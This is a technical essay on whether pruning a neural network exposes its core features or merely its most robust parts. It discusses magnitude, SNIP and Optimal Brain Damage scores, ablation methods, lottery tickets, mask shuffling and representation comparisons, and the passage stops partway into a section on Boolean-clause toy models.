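# Does heavy compression reveal a neural network's core features or only its most robust parts?

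## The argument that compression exposes what a network depends on

Pruning is the removal of parts of a trained neural network, usually by setting some of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to zero. Engineers prune networks to save memory, computing time and energy. Pruning also interests researchers who study how networks work, because a network can lose many of its weights and still perform well. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) pruned ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights and retrained the network. After eight rounds, only 16.8% of the weights were left, and accuracy still matched that of the original.

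Pruning had removed 83.2% of the weights without reducing accuracy. The remaining sixth may be what the network depended on all along, which would make it the place to look to understand the network. But these weights may instead be the ones that best withstand pruning and retraining, whatever they did before.

### What there is to remove

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. The neurons' outputs, called activations, change with the network's input, while the weights stay fixed after training. In image classifiers such as ResNet-50, the usual unit is the filter, a small set of weights that responds to one pattern wherever it occurs in the picture. Most language models are transformers. Their attention heads move information between positions in a text, and their MLP blocks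 are layers of ordinary neurons. Li and Subramani (2026) explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that every head and block reads from a shared channel, the residual stream, and adds its output back into it. Deleting a head therefore removes one term from a running sum, and later layers still receive the rest.

Pruning can remove single weights or whole units, such as a filter or a head with all its weights. Frankle and Bau removed single weights, so their pruned networks kept all their neurons but had fewer connections between them. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues, 2025) compares one-shot pruning, a single cut after training that is normally followed by retraining, with iterative pruning, a series of smaller cuts with retraining after each. An iterative schedule can remove the same number of weights each time or, like Frankle and Bau's, a fixed share of those that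 remain, so the cuts shrink as the network does. In the 2025 tests, one-shot pruning did better when the total cut was modest and iterative pruning did better when it was large. A network that has lost most of its weights has therefore often been retrained many times, and each round of retraining can change what the surviving weights do.

Two other common kinds of compression are quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and distillation, which trains a smaller network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Neither leaves a subset of the original parts, as pruning does, because quantisation keeps every part and distillation builds new ones.

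### Features and sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually want to know which features survive compression, because a surviving weight means little by itself. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, but the term has several technical uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activation space, entries in a learned dictionary, and nodes in a circuit (a subset of components and connections proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour). An experimenter can intervene on any of these internal units.

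Early work looked for features in single neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition: a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps with others. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling these directions apart. It is a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector **x** as

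**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₙ**d**ₙ

where **b** is a constant, the **d**s are directions from a large learned dictionary, and training pushes all but a few of the strengths f to zero for any one input. The hope is that each direction then stands for one recognisable property. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the idea to decades of work on sparse coding and date its use on models with billions of parameters to about mid-2024. SAEs have known faults. A dictionary can split one concept across several entries or merge related concepts into one, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes, so an entry that vanishes after pruning need not mean that the network lost the concept.

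Superposition also makes the pruned network harder to interpret. If features share neurons, they share weights, so knowing which weights survived is not enough to identify which features survived.

### Ablation

Interpretability researchers also remove parts of a network, but only temporarily. In an ablation, they replace a component's activity while the network runs and measure how much the output changes. Zero ablation replaces the activity with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average activity over many inputs, and resample ablation with its activity on a different, randomly chosen input.

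The choice of replacement makes a large difference. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways a replacement does harm. It deletes information about the current input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure, and it can "spoof" later layers by feeding them a value that suggests a different input or clashes with everything else they receive. To keep spoofing low, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested it on GPT-2-small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median head or MLP block, the damage under the best constant was only 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. Since the best constant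 also carries no information about the input, the extra damage under the other methods must come from spoofing, which made up almost nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation.

Pruning a whole head or neuron amounts to a permanent zero ablation unless retraining repairs the disruption. A component may therefore survive pruning because later layers malfunction when its output is set to zero, even if it carries little that the task requires. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports a result consistent with this. Zero ablation required keeping more components than mean ablation to maintain performance, so the number that appeared essential depended on what replaced the missing parts.

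### The argument in four premises

In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, proposed removing a network's least relevant units, partly so that a few simple rules could describe its behaviour. In 1990 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, deleted about 60% of the 2,578 free parameters of a network that read handwritten zip codes, and after retraining it performed almost as well as before. They mainly wanted better generalisation and speed, but they also wrote that a simple network has presumably "extracted the essence of the data and removed the redundancy from it". Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, describe selecting neurons as both a way to compress a network and a probe of how training has organised it.

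Spelled out, the inference has four premises:

1. A trained network contains structure that its task needs, together with slack that it could do without.
2. Compression removes the slack first.
3. What is left just before performance fails is therefore the needed structure.
4. That structure works in the compressed network as it did in the dense one, the original network before any removal.

Few dispute that networks have slack. Mozer and Smolensky were surprised to find that they could often delete a hidden unit and still meet their performance criterion without further training. Mele and colleagues built a network whose slack is known exactly. Its ten hidden neurons are five copies of each neuron in a two-neuron "teacher". One copy of each carries all the information, and their selection method finds such a pair using only activation statistics. But nothing distinguishes a chosen copy from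 the other four, and all ten neurons contribute to the original network's output.

The evidence that pruning removes redundant parts first is weaker than it looks. In *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017) argued that it does. They pruned AlexNet, an older image classifier, by repeatedly removing the filter whose loss reduced accuracy least. In its second layer, they could remove 102 of 256 filters while accuracy fell from 57% to 54%. They had sorted the filters by eye into 30 groups that respond to similar patterns, and the procedure tended to leave at least one filter in each group, which they took as a sign that it was removing duplicates. But the groups average between eight and nine filters, and removing 102 filters at random would eliminate a given group of eight less than once in a thousand tries, so random pruning would also usually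 leave at least one filter in a group of that size.

The third premise needs a definite point at which performance fails. Pesce (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, found such a point in two small networks, of four and five layers, which collapsed abruptly as he pruned and retrained them. ResNet-50 declined more gradually. Frankle and Bau measured a loss of one percentage point with 10% of the weights left and a steeper fall after that. So where "just before failure" lies depends on how much loss the experimenter tolerates and which average they watch. When Abbasi-Asl and Yu compressed single layers of AlexNet to a relative loss of about 5% overall, only 37% to 49% of the image categories, depending on the layer, kept their accuracy to within 3%. The network may already have lost structure that the other categories needed.

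Researchers often assume the fourth premise without testing it. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) describes a small network that distinguishes the digits 4 and 9. Two-dimensional plots of its hidden activations showed the same two clean clusters before and after 95% of its weights were removed, and the paper concludes that the surviving subnetwork preserves the original feature space. The plots are not enough to support that conclusion, because any network that separates two classes well is likely to produce two clusters, however it does so. The ResNet-50 result raises the same worry. Frankle and Bau reset the surviving weights to values from early in training before each retraining, which, as they point out, gives a pruned network the opportunity to learn entirely new representations.

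### Survival as robustness

The rival reading is that survival measures how well a part withstands compression. A weight may survive because it is large and the rule deletes small weights, or because retraining made the network depend on it more. As early as 1992, *Second order derivatives for network pruning* noted that deleting the smallest weights often removes the wrong ones, since small weights can be necessary for low error.

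Mozer and Smolensky showed that the size of a network's weights can be a poor measure of how much the network needs each input. They trained a network with four inputs. The first predicted the answer perfectly, so the network needed no others, while the third had a correlation of only 0.2 with the answer. Over 100 runs, the average weight was 3.15 on the first input and 0.83 on the third, a ratio of about four to one. But removing the first input raised the error by 5.36, while removing the third raised it by 0.06, a ratio of about ninety to one. The weights had followed the correlations in the training data, so judging the inputs by weight size would greatly overrate the third.

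If compression exposes the structure a network needs, different ways of choosing parts should select roughly the same ones. Li and Subramani's results from language models weigh against this. They used two methods to score attention heads and MLP blocks, and for each task selected the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the inputs. On a scale from 0 (disjoint) to 1 (identical), the two methods' selections for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while a single method's selections for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. They did not compress the models, so this is only indirect evidence about which parts survive compression, but most pruning rules use scores of some kind.

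The parts that survive compression may still matter to the dense network, since a part can be both heavily used and robust. The rival reading is only that survival alone doesn't show that the network uses a part.

### Four meanings of "core"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "core", which covers at least four properties.

A part may be core because the dense network uses it to produce the behaviour. This is the sense that matters for explaining the original network, and testing it requires interventions on that network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) insist on this in *Causal Abstraction*, where they warn against "just-so" stories that have no connection to a model's internal workings.

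A set of parts is *sufficient* if it still produces the behaviour when everything else is ablated, and *necessary* if the behaviour suffers when the set is ablated. Removing anything from a network usually does some harm, so Li and Subramani measure necessity against a control. They compare the accuracy after ablating the set with the accuracy after ablating an equally large random set of the same kinds of component, and divide the difference by the intact model's accuracy. A set can pass this test without being very specific to the task. When they chose heads and MLP blocks by one of their two methods, ablating a task's own circuit did on average only 0.7 percentage points more harm than ablating another task's circuit.

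Finally, a part may *recur* whenever someone retrains the network from different random weights. Recurrence would suggest that the task requires the part, rather than that it arose by accident in one training run.

A toy problem from Mozer and Smolensky shows that part of a network can have one of these properties without the others. A network must sort pictures of trains into eastbound and westbound, using seven features of each train. Either of two pairs of features is enough: a long car with a triangular load, or an open car with white wheels. Because six of the seven features correlate with the answer, the trained network uses nearly all of them. Mozer and Smolensky then trimmed the inputs to two, retraining along the way, and one of the two pairs remained in each of 100 runs. Random trimming would leave one of these pairs 9.5% of the time, and other procedures they tried did so in 50%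 to 90% of runs. The surviving pair is sufficient but not necessary, because the other pair would also have worked, and nothing in the task guarantees that the same pair will survive again. It also doesn't fully describe the original network, which used nearly all the features, so someone who saw only the trimmed network would infer a two-feature rule that the original never followed on its own.

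The same pattern can occur inside a network when either of two parts is enough to switch on a third. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this an OR gate and proves that tests that start from the intact network and disrupt its parts cannot fully recover the gate. When one part is disrupted, the other keeps the output on, so both look dispensable. In an AND gate, the output requires both parts, so disrupting either one switches it off.

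Frankle and Bau made the general question measurable by asking how pruning affects a network's interpretability. They considered three hypotheses. Pruning might make no substantial difference until accuracy falls. It might improve interpretability, because unnecessary parameters only obscure a simpler function underneath, which is the hope behind the four premises. Or it might reduce interpretability, because a smaller network has to pack its representations together so tightly that human concepts are hard to find in them. To measure interpretability, they counted the units whose activity lines up with image regions that people have labelled with a concept, such as a colour, a texture or an object. A unit can match a concept without the network using that unit, so even results that clearly supported one hypothesis would leave open whether the surviving parts are core in any of the four senses.

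## How the pruning rule decides which parts survive

If different pruning rules keep different parts of a network, then which parts survive depends on the rule as well as the network. *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks* (2020) notes that there is no obvious natural order for removing a network's parameters, so whoever prunes has to choose one. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) describe this as giving every weight a score, then turning the scores into a mask, a list of ones and zeros marking which weights stay. The score usually represents importance, but each formula defines importance differently.

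### What the scores measure

Magnitude pruning scores a weight by its size:

score = |w|

Magnitude pruning assumes that the smallest weights matter least, as *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective* (2023) points out. It ignores how strong a signal each weight carries and what later layers do with that signal. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Frankle and colleagues note that some rescalings of the weights in such a network leave its output unchanged, such as doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it. Magnitude pruning can therefore remove different weights from two networks that compute the same function.

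Other rules estimate how much the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, would change if a weight became zero. For a single weight the estimate is

change in loss ≈ −g·w + ½·h·w²

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight and h is its curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes.

The SNIP rule uses only the slope of the loss, g, and gives each weight w the score |g·w|. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, derive this family of scores and stress that it treats each weight as if the others would stay in place. Because SNIP takes the absolute value, it gives the same score to a weight whose removal would lower the loss and one whose removal would raise it by the same amount. First-order scores also lose their meaning when training has fully converged, because the average slope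 is then close to zero.

Optimal Brain Damage, the 1990 method of Le Cun, Denker and Solla, takes that zero slope as its starting point. Only the curvature term remains, so the score is

score = ½·h·w²

Optimal Brain Damage can rank a small weight above a large one if the loss curves sharply around the small one. But removing two weights together also changes the loss by h₁₂·w₁·w₂, where h₁₂ measures how much the effect of changing one weight depends on the other. The method leaves this term out, so it can misjudge weights that do the same job.

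Wanda, a rule for pruning large language models, needs no slopes or curvatures. It runs a sample of text through the model and scores each weight by

score = |w|·‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the norm (the overall size) of the activation that enters through the weight across the sample. The square of this score is exactly the squared error that deleting the weight causes in the output of its own neuron. Wanda thus corrects magnitude's blindness to the signal, but it ignores correlations between incoming signals, and it ignores whether anything downstream uses the neuron's output.

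Random removal uses no information about the network, so it serves as the control. A scoring rule is informative only if pruning with it works better than pruning at random.

### Five units and two features

A small example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose a layer has to produce the output 2A + 0.9B, where A and B are independent features of the input, each with mean zero and variance 1. Four units each emit A with an output weight of 0.5, and a fifth emits B with an output weight of 0.9. Because A and B are independent, the mean squared error is the square of the missing amount of A plus the square of the missing amount of B.

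Removing all of A raises the loss by 4.0 and removing B raises it by 0.81, so A matters about five times as much. But removing a single A unit raises the loss by only 0.25, so B's one unit looks more important than a unit of A.

When the layer is reduced to one unit, magnitude pruning keeps the largest weight, which belongs to B, and the error is 4.0. Wanda also keeps B, since all five activations have the same norm. Optimal Brain Damage does the same when it makes all its cuts at once, because the curvature is 2 for every weight, which gives scores of 0.25 for each A unit and 0.81 for B. The first-order score is zero for all five units because the full layer makes no error, so it cannot rank them. Picking the survivor at random would leave an A unit four times out of five, for an average error of 3.25, compared with 4.0 for the three rules that keep B.

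Greedy removal works differently. At each step it removes whichever unit raises the error least and then measures again.

| Units present | Error if an A unit goes | Error if the B unit goes | Unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.81 | A |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.06 | A |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.81 | B |
| 2 | 3.06 | already gone | A |

An A unit survives, leaving an error of 3.06. Refitting its weight from 0.5 to 2 restores all of A and reduces the error to 0.81, the lowest possible with one unit.

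Retraining between cuts can change which part survives, even when the pruning rule stays the same. Suppose magnitude pruning removes one A unit and the layer then retrains. The three remaining A weights each grow from 0.5 to 0.67. After the next cut, the remaining two grow to 1.0, which makes B's 0.9 the smallest weight. Magnitude pruning then removes B, and one more cut leaves a single A unit of weight 2. If the same rule had removed all but one unit in a single cut, it would have kept B.

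Which of the four A units survives is an accident, as with the copied neurons in Mele and colleagues' network. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) describes a procedure that finds pairs of neurons with very similar activations, removes one of each pair at random, and then retrains the network. Applying it repeatedly to the five units would leave B and one A unit, and retraining could then restore the output exactly.

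Real networks contain units with overlapping functions. Arora and Teuscher cite work on circuits in which many units of an image network detect shifted versions of the same basic feature. A pruning rule that scores units one by one can easily underestimate the importance of a feature spread over many of them.

### Measuring the loss directly

Greedy removal is a form of progressive pruning that removes a part, measures the damage, and repeats. It avoids the approximations in the formulas and accounts for the parts already removed. Abbasi-Asl and Yu used it on AlexNet's filters. When they removed half the filters in a single layer without retraining, accuracy was 16% to 25% higher, depending on the layer, than under the best competing rule, which ranked filters by their average outgoing weight.

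Removing 102 of 256 filters this way takes about 21,000 accuracy measurements, because every remaining filter is tested again at each step. That is feasible for a few hundred filters but not for millions of separate weights, so most pruning relies on a formula.

Progressive pruning also produces an order of removal, but that order is not necessarily a ranking of importance. When Abbasi-Asl and Yu pruned AlexNet, 17 of the first 20 filters removed from the first layer responded mainly to colour, as did 14 of the first 20 removed from the second. They took this as evidence that shape matters more than colour for recognising objects. But the colour filters may have gone early because they duplicated one another. In the five-unit example, the first two units removed both carried A, the more important feature, because copies of it remained. Comparing the damage from removing all the colour filters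 together with the damage from removing the same number of shape filters would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The order of removal also depends on which image categories are used to measure errors, so a different mix of test images could change the order for the same network. Abbasi-Asl and Yu computed each filter's effect separately for each of the 1,000 image categories. One filter in the fifth layer mattered most for categories with smooth curves, such as steel arch bridges and soup bowls, and much less for mailbags and altars. Removing some filters can even improve accuracy for some categories.

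Some methods learn the scores instead of calculating them. Adamczewski and Park (2021), in *Dirichlet Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, froze a trained image classifier and multiplied each channel (the output of one filter) by an adjustable importance value. The values in a layer had to add up to 1, so a larger value for one channel left less for the others. They then removed the channels with low learned values and retrained the rest. They describe the compact network as "containing only crucial features for a task at hand". Learned values use more information than weight size, but they don't solve the problem of duplicates. If several channels are interchangeable, as the four A units are, the data can determine only their combined share. The split among them depends on the method's prior assumptions and the details of the optimisation.

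### Shuffled and random masks

A mask specifies how many weights each layer keeps and which ones. To separate the effects of the two, the experimenter shuffles the mask's ones and zeros within each layer, so that every layer keeps the same number of weights, and then trains the network as before. If accuracy stays the same, the rule had found a useful number of weights to keep in each layer, but its choice of individual weights did not improve accuracy.

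Frankle and colleagues ran this control on masks made before training, when all the weights had their random starting values. They tested magnitude, SNIP and two further rules. GraSP is designed to preserve the gradients that drive learning, and SynFlow, which uses no data, scores weights by the strength of the paths that run through them. On image classifiers including ResNet-20 and VGG-16, networks pruned by each of the four rules were at least as accurate with shuffled masks. Drawing new starting values for the surviving weights made no difference. With GraSP, accuracy was also the same when the researchers kept the weights it ranked as least important.

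The scale problem also explains the result for magnitude pruning. The spread of a layer's starting weights normally depends on the layer's size, and before training, magnitude pruning reflects only those differences in spread. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same spread, magnitude pruning removed the same share of each layer, as random pruning would.

Even the share of weights removed from each layer could vary widely with little effect on accuracy. On ResNet-20, SynFlow removed less than 30% of the weights in the early layers, while GraSP removed more than 60%. At the highest sparsity that pruning after training could reach without reducing accuracy, the best and worst of the four rules differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point.

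Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, reached a similar conclusion independently. They let SNIP and GraSP choose masks using scrambled images with random labels, then trained the resulting networks on proper images. Accuracy did not suffer. They went on to drop scoring altogether. For a ResNet with L layers, they made the share of weights kept in layer l roughly proportional to

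(L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1)

so that later layers keep less, and chose the positions at random. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 98% of ResNet-32's weights removed. The random masks reached 89.1% accuracy, against 89.2% for GraSP and 87.9% for SNIP. The dense network reached 94.6%.

Masks found after training behave differently. When Frankle and colleagues pruned a trained ResNet-20 by magnitude and retrained it, it matched the dense network up to a sparsity of 73.8%. With a shuffled mask, it matched the dense network only up to 49%. The choice of individual weights began to matter early, after about 5,000 training steps. But this held less for the other rules. After training, shuffling SNIP's mask made little difference on VGG-16, and shuffling SynFlow's mask improved accuracy on ResNet-20.

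Even with magnitude pruning, the pattern of surviving connections may matter little without their trained values. When Frankle and colleagues kept the original mask on ResNet-20 but gave the surviving weights new random values, the network again matched full accuracy only up to 49% sparsity, no better than with a shuffled mask. On ResNet-18 and VGG-16, however, the original mask with new values beat the shuffled one at higher sparsities, so the pattern carried some information of its own in those networks.

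Su and colleagues found the same dependence on trained values when they studied what they call lottery tickets. To make one, they trained a network, pruned it by magnitude and reset the surviving weights to their original starting values. Shuffling the mask, which records which weights survive, did no harm even though the mask came from a trained network. Shuffling did matter when the surviving weights kept their trained values. With 95% of ResNet-32's weights removed, the retrained network reached 93.0% on CIFAR-10. When Su and colleagues shuffled the trained values among each layer's surviving connections, it reached 91.3%, about the same as the lottery ticket's 91.4%. They did not shuffle the mask in this case because they expected any network that failed the milder test to fail the harsher one too.

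Together, these results suggest that a magnitude mask mainly shows where a trained network's large weights are. Those weights are a useful starting point for further training, but this does not mean that the dense network relied on each of them for a particular behaviour, or that the task requires those connections.

Frankle and colleagues left open whether the failure before training was the fault of the rules or of pruning so early. Arora and Teuscher offer evidence against the rules. They compared SNIP and GraSP masks on the very quantities that these rules are meant to optimise, using an untrained VGG-16. At high sparsity, plain magnitude masks sometimes did better. Arora and Teuscher blame the habit of scoring weights separately, and their own method instead adjusts the probability of keeping every weight at once, aiming to reproduce the dense network's outputs. (Related searches look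 for "supermasks", which make a random network perform well without training its weights.)

In their tests on ResNet-20 with 1.44% of the weights left, this joint search reached 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 67.7% for SNIP and 62.6% for GraSP. It had the advantage of starting after 7.5 passes through the training data, whereas SNIP and GraSP scored an untrained network. Shuffling the masks lowered accuracy, both for the joint search and for a separate version that ran before any training. A rule can therefore find specific, useful combinations of weights even in an untrained network, where they cannot be structure that the network has learned to use.

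*A Closer Look at Structured Pruning for Neural Network Compression* compared image classifiers pruned by removing whole channels with smaller versions of the same designs trained from scratch, and the smaller versions consistently did better. The pruned architectures also became much more competitive when they were retrained from scratch. The inherited weights seem to have been a handicap here, whereas in the experiments that removed single weights, they were the most valuable thing the mask preserved.

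### Comparing representations before and after pruning

Accuracy cannot show whether a pruned network still represents its inputs as the original did. Blakeney, Yan and Zong (2020) examined this in *Is Pruning Compression?* using SVCCA. *SVCCA* (2017) introduced this technique for comparing layers, including layers of networks with different starting weights.

SVCCA records how every neuron in two layers responds to the same images. It discards directions along which activations vary little, then finds pairs of directions, one from each layer, that correlate as strongly as possible. The average correlation is the similarity score. Because a direction can combine several neurons, two layers can match perfectly even if no neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. In the five-unit example, a layer with one A unit and the B unit would match the original completely. SVCCA is therefore better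 than comparing masks for studying which features survive.

Blakeney and colleagues pruned three kinds of image classifier by magnitude, removing the same share of weights from every layer except the last, which they left intact. They compared three versions of each pruned network. The first kept the trained values of its surviving weights and was then retrained. The second had the same pruning mask but was trained from new random weights. The third had new random weights and a random mask of the same sparsity. The table gives some of their accuracies on CIFAR-10, where the dense ResNet-34 reached 92.6% and the dense VGG-16 88.7%.

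| Network and sparsity | Magnitude mask, trained weights | Magnitude mask, new weights | Random mask, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, 75% | 91.2% | 89.9% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-34, 90% | 87.2% | 88.4% | 87.2% |
| VGG-16, 45% | 88.6% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16, 75% | 87.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

With new weights, the magnitude mask had little or no advantage over the random one. For ResNet-34, the median similarity of the representations to the original was below 50% at every sparsity for both masks, with a negligible difference between them. Blakeney and colleagues concluded from this that the sparsity structures found by pruning single weights "are not inherently important or useful".

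That conclusion is sound for the pattern of connections alone, and it fits the shuffling results. It is much weaker for the surviving weights, because giving them new values erased whatever they had learned. VGG-16 pruned to 75% sparsity reached 87.4% with its trained weights, but the same mask with new weights did no better than guessing among ten categories. It is also hard to say how much of the mismatch in the similarity scores is due to pruning without a score for two dense networks trained from different starting weights, which would not match perfectly either.

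The version that kept its trained weights gives more direct evidence of whether the surviving structure works as it did before. For this version, Blakeney and colleagues pruned ResNet-34 in stages, retraining as they went. Its representations stayed fairly close to the original's at 30% sparsity but moved further away as sparsity rose. Accuracy at 80% sparsity was still 92.6%, the same as the dense network's. In a ResNet at 90% sparsity, the layers near the output changed fastest during retraining, and the researchers describe the process as evolution rather than compression.

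This is evidence against assuming that a heavily pruned network works like its dense parent, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of removing weights from the effect of the extra training. Retraining the dense network for equally long would have helped separate the two. The size of the change also depends on how one measures it. *Investigating Similarity Metrics for CNNs and Unstructured Pruning* (2020) compared pruned and unpruned layers using several similarity measures and emphasised how much the results differed from one measure to another.

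## What retraining and mask search add to a pruned network

Most heavily pruned networks, including Blakeney and colleagues' ResNet-34, have been retrained repeatedly, and sometimes a researcher has also searched for a mask that makes them work. Either step can create structure that the dense network never had, so a feature in the pruned network may be new.

### The lottery-ticket procedure

Frankle and Carbin made retraining central to pruning research in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). They proposed that a dense network contains small subnetworks that could have learned the task alone. The procedure for finding one, in its current form, has six steps:

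1. Give the network random weights and, in most later versions, train it briefly.
2. Save a copy of the weights. This is the rewind point.
3. Train the network to the end.
4. Remove the smallest surviving weights, typically 20% of them.
5. Reset the remaining weights to their saved values.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the network is sparse enough, then train it one last time.

If the final network is as accurate as the dense one, the masked network at the rewind point is a winning ticket. Step 5 discards everything the surviving weights learned after the rewind point. Only the mask carries over to the next round, so each sparse network has to relearn its features.

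Frankle and Carbin tested whether the starting weights matter by keeping a ticket's mask and drawing new random weights for it. They used a small network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With about 21% of the weights left, the original ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times faster than the version with new weights and was half a percentage point more accurate. The versions with new weights fell below the dense network's accuracy at that sparsity, whereas the original tickets did so only when 2.9% of the weights remained.

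Larger networks need a later rewind point. Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that sparse versions of ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 fell short of dense accuracy when they reset the weights to their random starting values. The sparse networks matched dense accuracy when the weights were instead reset to their values at step 2,000 of training on CIFAR-10 or step 5,000 on ImageNet. Su and colleagues reset ResNet-32 to its random starting values, so shuffling their tickets' masks may have done no harm because those tickets were not winning tickets to begin with.

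Retraining also affects which weights go in the next cut. Paul and colleagues estimated how many weights one cut can remove before retraining can no longer restore the accuracy. If the error surface around the trained network is shaped like a bowl and the cut is random, then

largest removable share ≈ average of r² / (R² + r²)

Here R is the overall size of the removed weights, which is how far removing them moves the network. Each r is how far the network could move in one direction before its error rose too much, and the average covers all directions. If every r equaled R, half the weights could be removed. Removing small weights keeps R low, and Paul and colleagues found that it also tends to move the network in directions where the error rises slowly.

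After a cut, few small weights remain. Retraining from the rewind point and continuing from the trained weights with the full learning-rate schedule both produce new small weights. Continuing at the low learning rate that normally ends training produces fewer, and this method fails at sparsities the other two can reach. In later rounds, magnitude pruning therefore selects among weights whose sizes result from retraining. In the five-unit example, retraining between cuts determined whether A or B survived.

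Repeated pruning can produce an easily visible structure. In a fully connected network, every first-layer neuron receives the whole image. *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* discusses the finding that these neurons come to respond to small local patches after iterative magnitude pruning. Convolutional networks have this structure by design. Someone who studied only the pruned network might conclude that the dense network also worked patch by patch.

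### Choosing a mask is a form of learning

Resetting the weights does not remove every trace of training, because the mask comes from trained weights. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) argue in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* that masking itself acts as training. Many of the weights that magnitude pruning deletes were shrinking during training, so setting them to zero moves them further in the same direction.

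Zhou and colleagues tested different treatments of the pruned weights in small image classifiers. Freezing these weights at their starting values instead of at zero usually made the networks perform worse. They then set to zero only the pruned weights that had shrunk during training and froze the rest at their starting values. These networks did as well as ordinary lottery tickets, in which all pruned weights are zero, at low sparsity and better at high sparsity. Setting to zero only the pruned weights that had grown worked worse than freezing all the pruned weights at their starting values.

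The exact starting values of the surviving weights mattered less than Frankle and Carbin's experiment suggests. When Zhou and colleagues gave all the surviving weights in a layer the same starting magnitude but kept their original signs, the networks trained about as well as the original tickets. The networks did not train as well when the signs were random.

If masking is a form of training, a mask alone might make an untrained network work. Zhou and colleagues trained a copy of a network with random weights, found which weights ended up largest, and kept only those weights in the untrained original. The masked network classified nearly 40% of MNIST digits correctly, against about 10% for guessing. They call such a mask a supermask. Masks worked better when each surviving weight also had to have kept its sign during training.

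They then trained the masks directly. Each weight stayed fixed at its random starting value, and gradient descent adjusted the probability of keeping it. Rescaling the surviving weights to compensate for the missing ones improved the results further. The table gives the best accuracies for the MNIST network and for a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

| Weights and mask | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
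|---|---|---|
| Random weights, mask from the better rule | 79.3% | 24.0% |
| Signs of the random weights only, same rule | 86.3% | 41.0% |
| Random weights, learned mask | 95.3% | 65.3% |
| Random weights, learned mask, rescaled | 97.8% | 76.3% |
| Trained weights | 97.7% | 78.3% |

The MNIST network has 266,000 weights, so its mask contains 266,000 yes-or-no choices, and training can fit them to the task just as it fits weights. The edge-popup algorithm, which Ramanujan and colleagues introduced in 2020, shows how close the two processes are. It gives every connection a score and runs the network using only the connections with the highest scores. As Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) explain in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, it then updates each score s by

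s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I) · Z · w

where α is the learning rate, L the loss, I the total input to the receiving neuron, Z the output of the sending neuron and w the fixed weight between them. The product (∂L/∂I)·Z is the slope that ordinary training would use to change w. Edge-popup multiplies it by w and changes the score instead.

A supermask cannot reveal what the unmasked network was doing, because that network performed only at chance. The mask search created the working solution by selecting from random weights. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to masks that researchers optimise to isolate one behaviour of a trained model, since the search may assemble a mechanism that the model did not use.

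### What a mask encodes

Paul and colleagues describe the information in a lottery-ticket mask geometrically. Every possible setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. A mask fixes some weights at zero, which restricts training to a flat slice of that space. Pruning succeeds when the slice passes through the region of low error that surrounds the previous round's network.

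To check this, they moved in a straight line from one round's trained network to the next and measured the error along the way. In the later rounds, the error stayed low as long as pruning preserved accuracy, and a barrier of high error appeared when pruning began to fail. The mask only had to guide training roughly, since the network still trained into the same low-error region when they moved it at the rewind point as far as the mask had, but in a random direction.

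This continuity between neighbouring rounds does not extend back to the dense network. The straight line from the dense network to its first pruned version could cross an error barrier, and on ImageNet a barrier also separated the earliest and last sparse networks that matched dense accuracy. A series of small steps can therefore end in a different region from the one where it began. These tests measure only error, and two networks in the same low-error region may still use different features.

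### Boolean clauses and readable features

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, trained small networks whose features they could read directly, to see which features a ticket preserves. Each network receives a list of true-or-false inputs and is trained to output whether any of several clauses is satisfied. A clause is satisfied when all four of its inputs are true.

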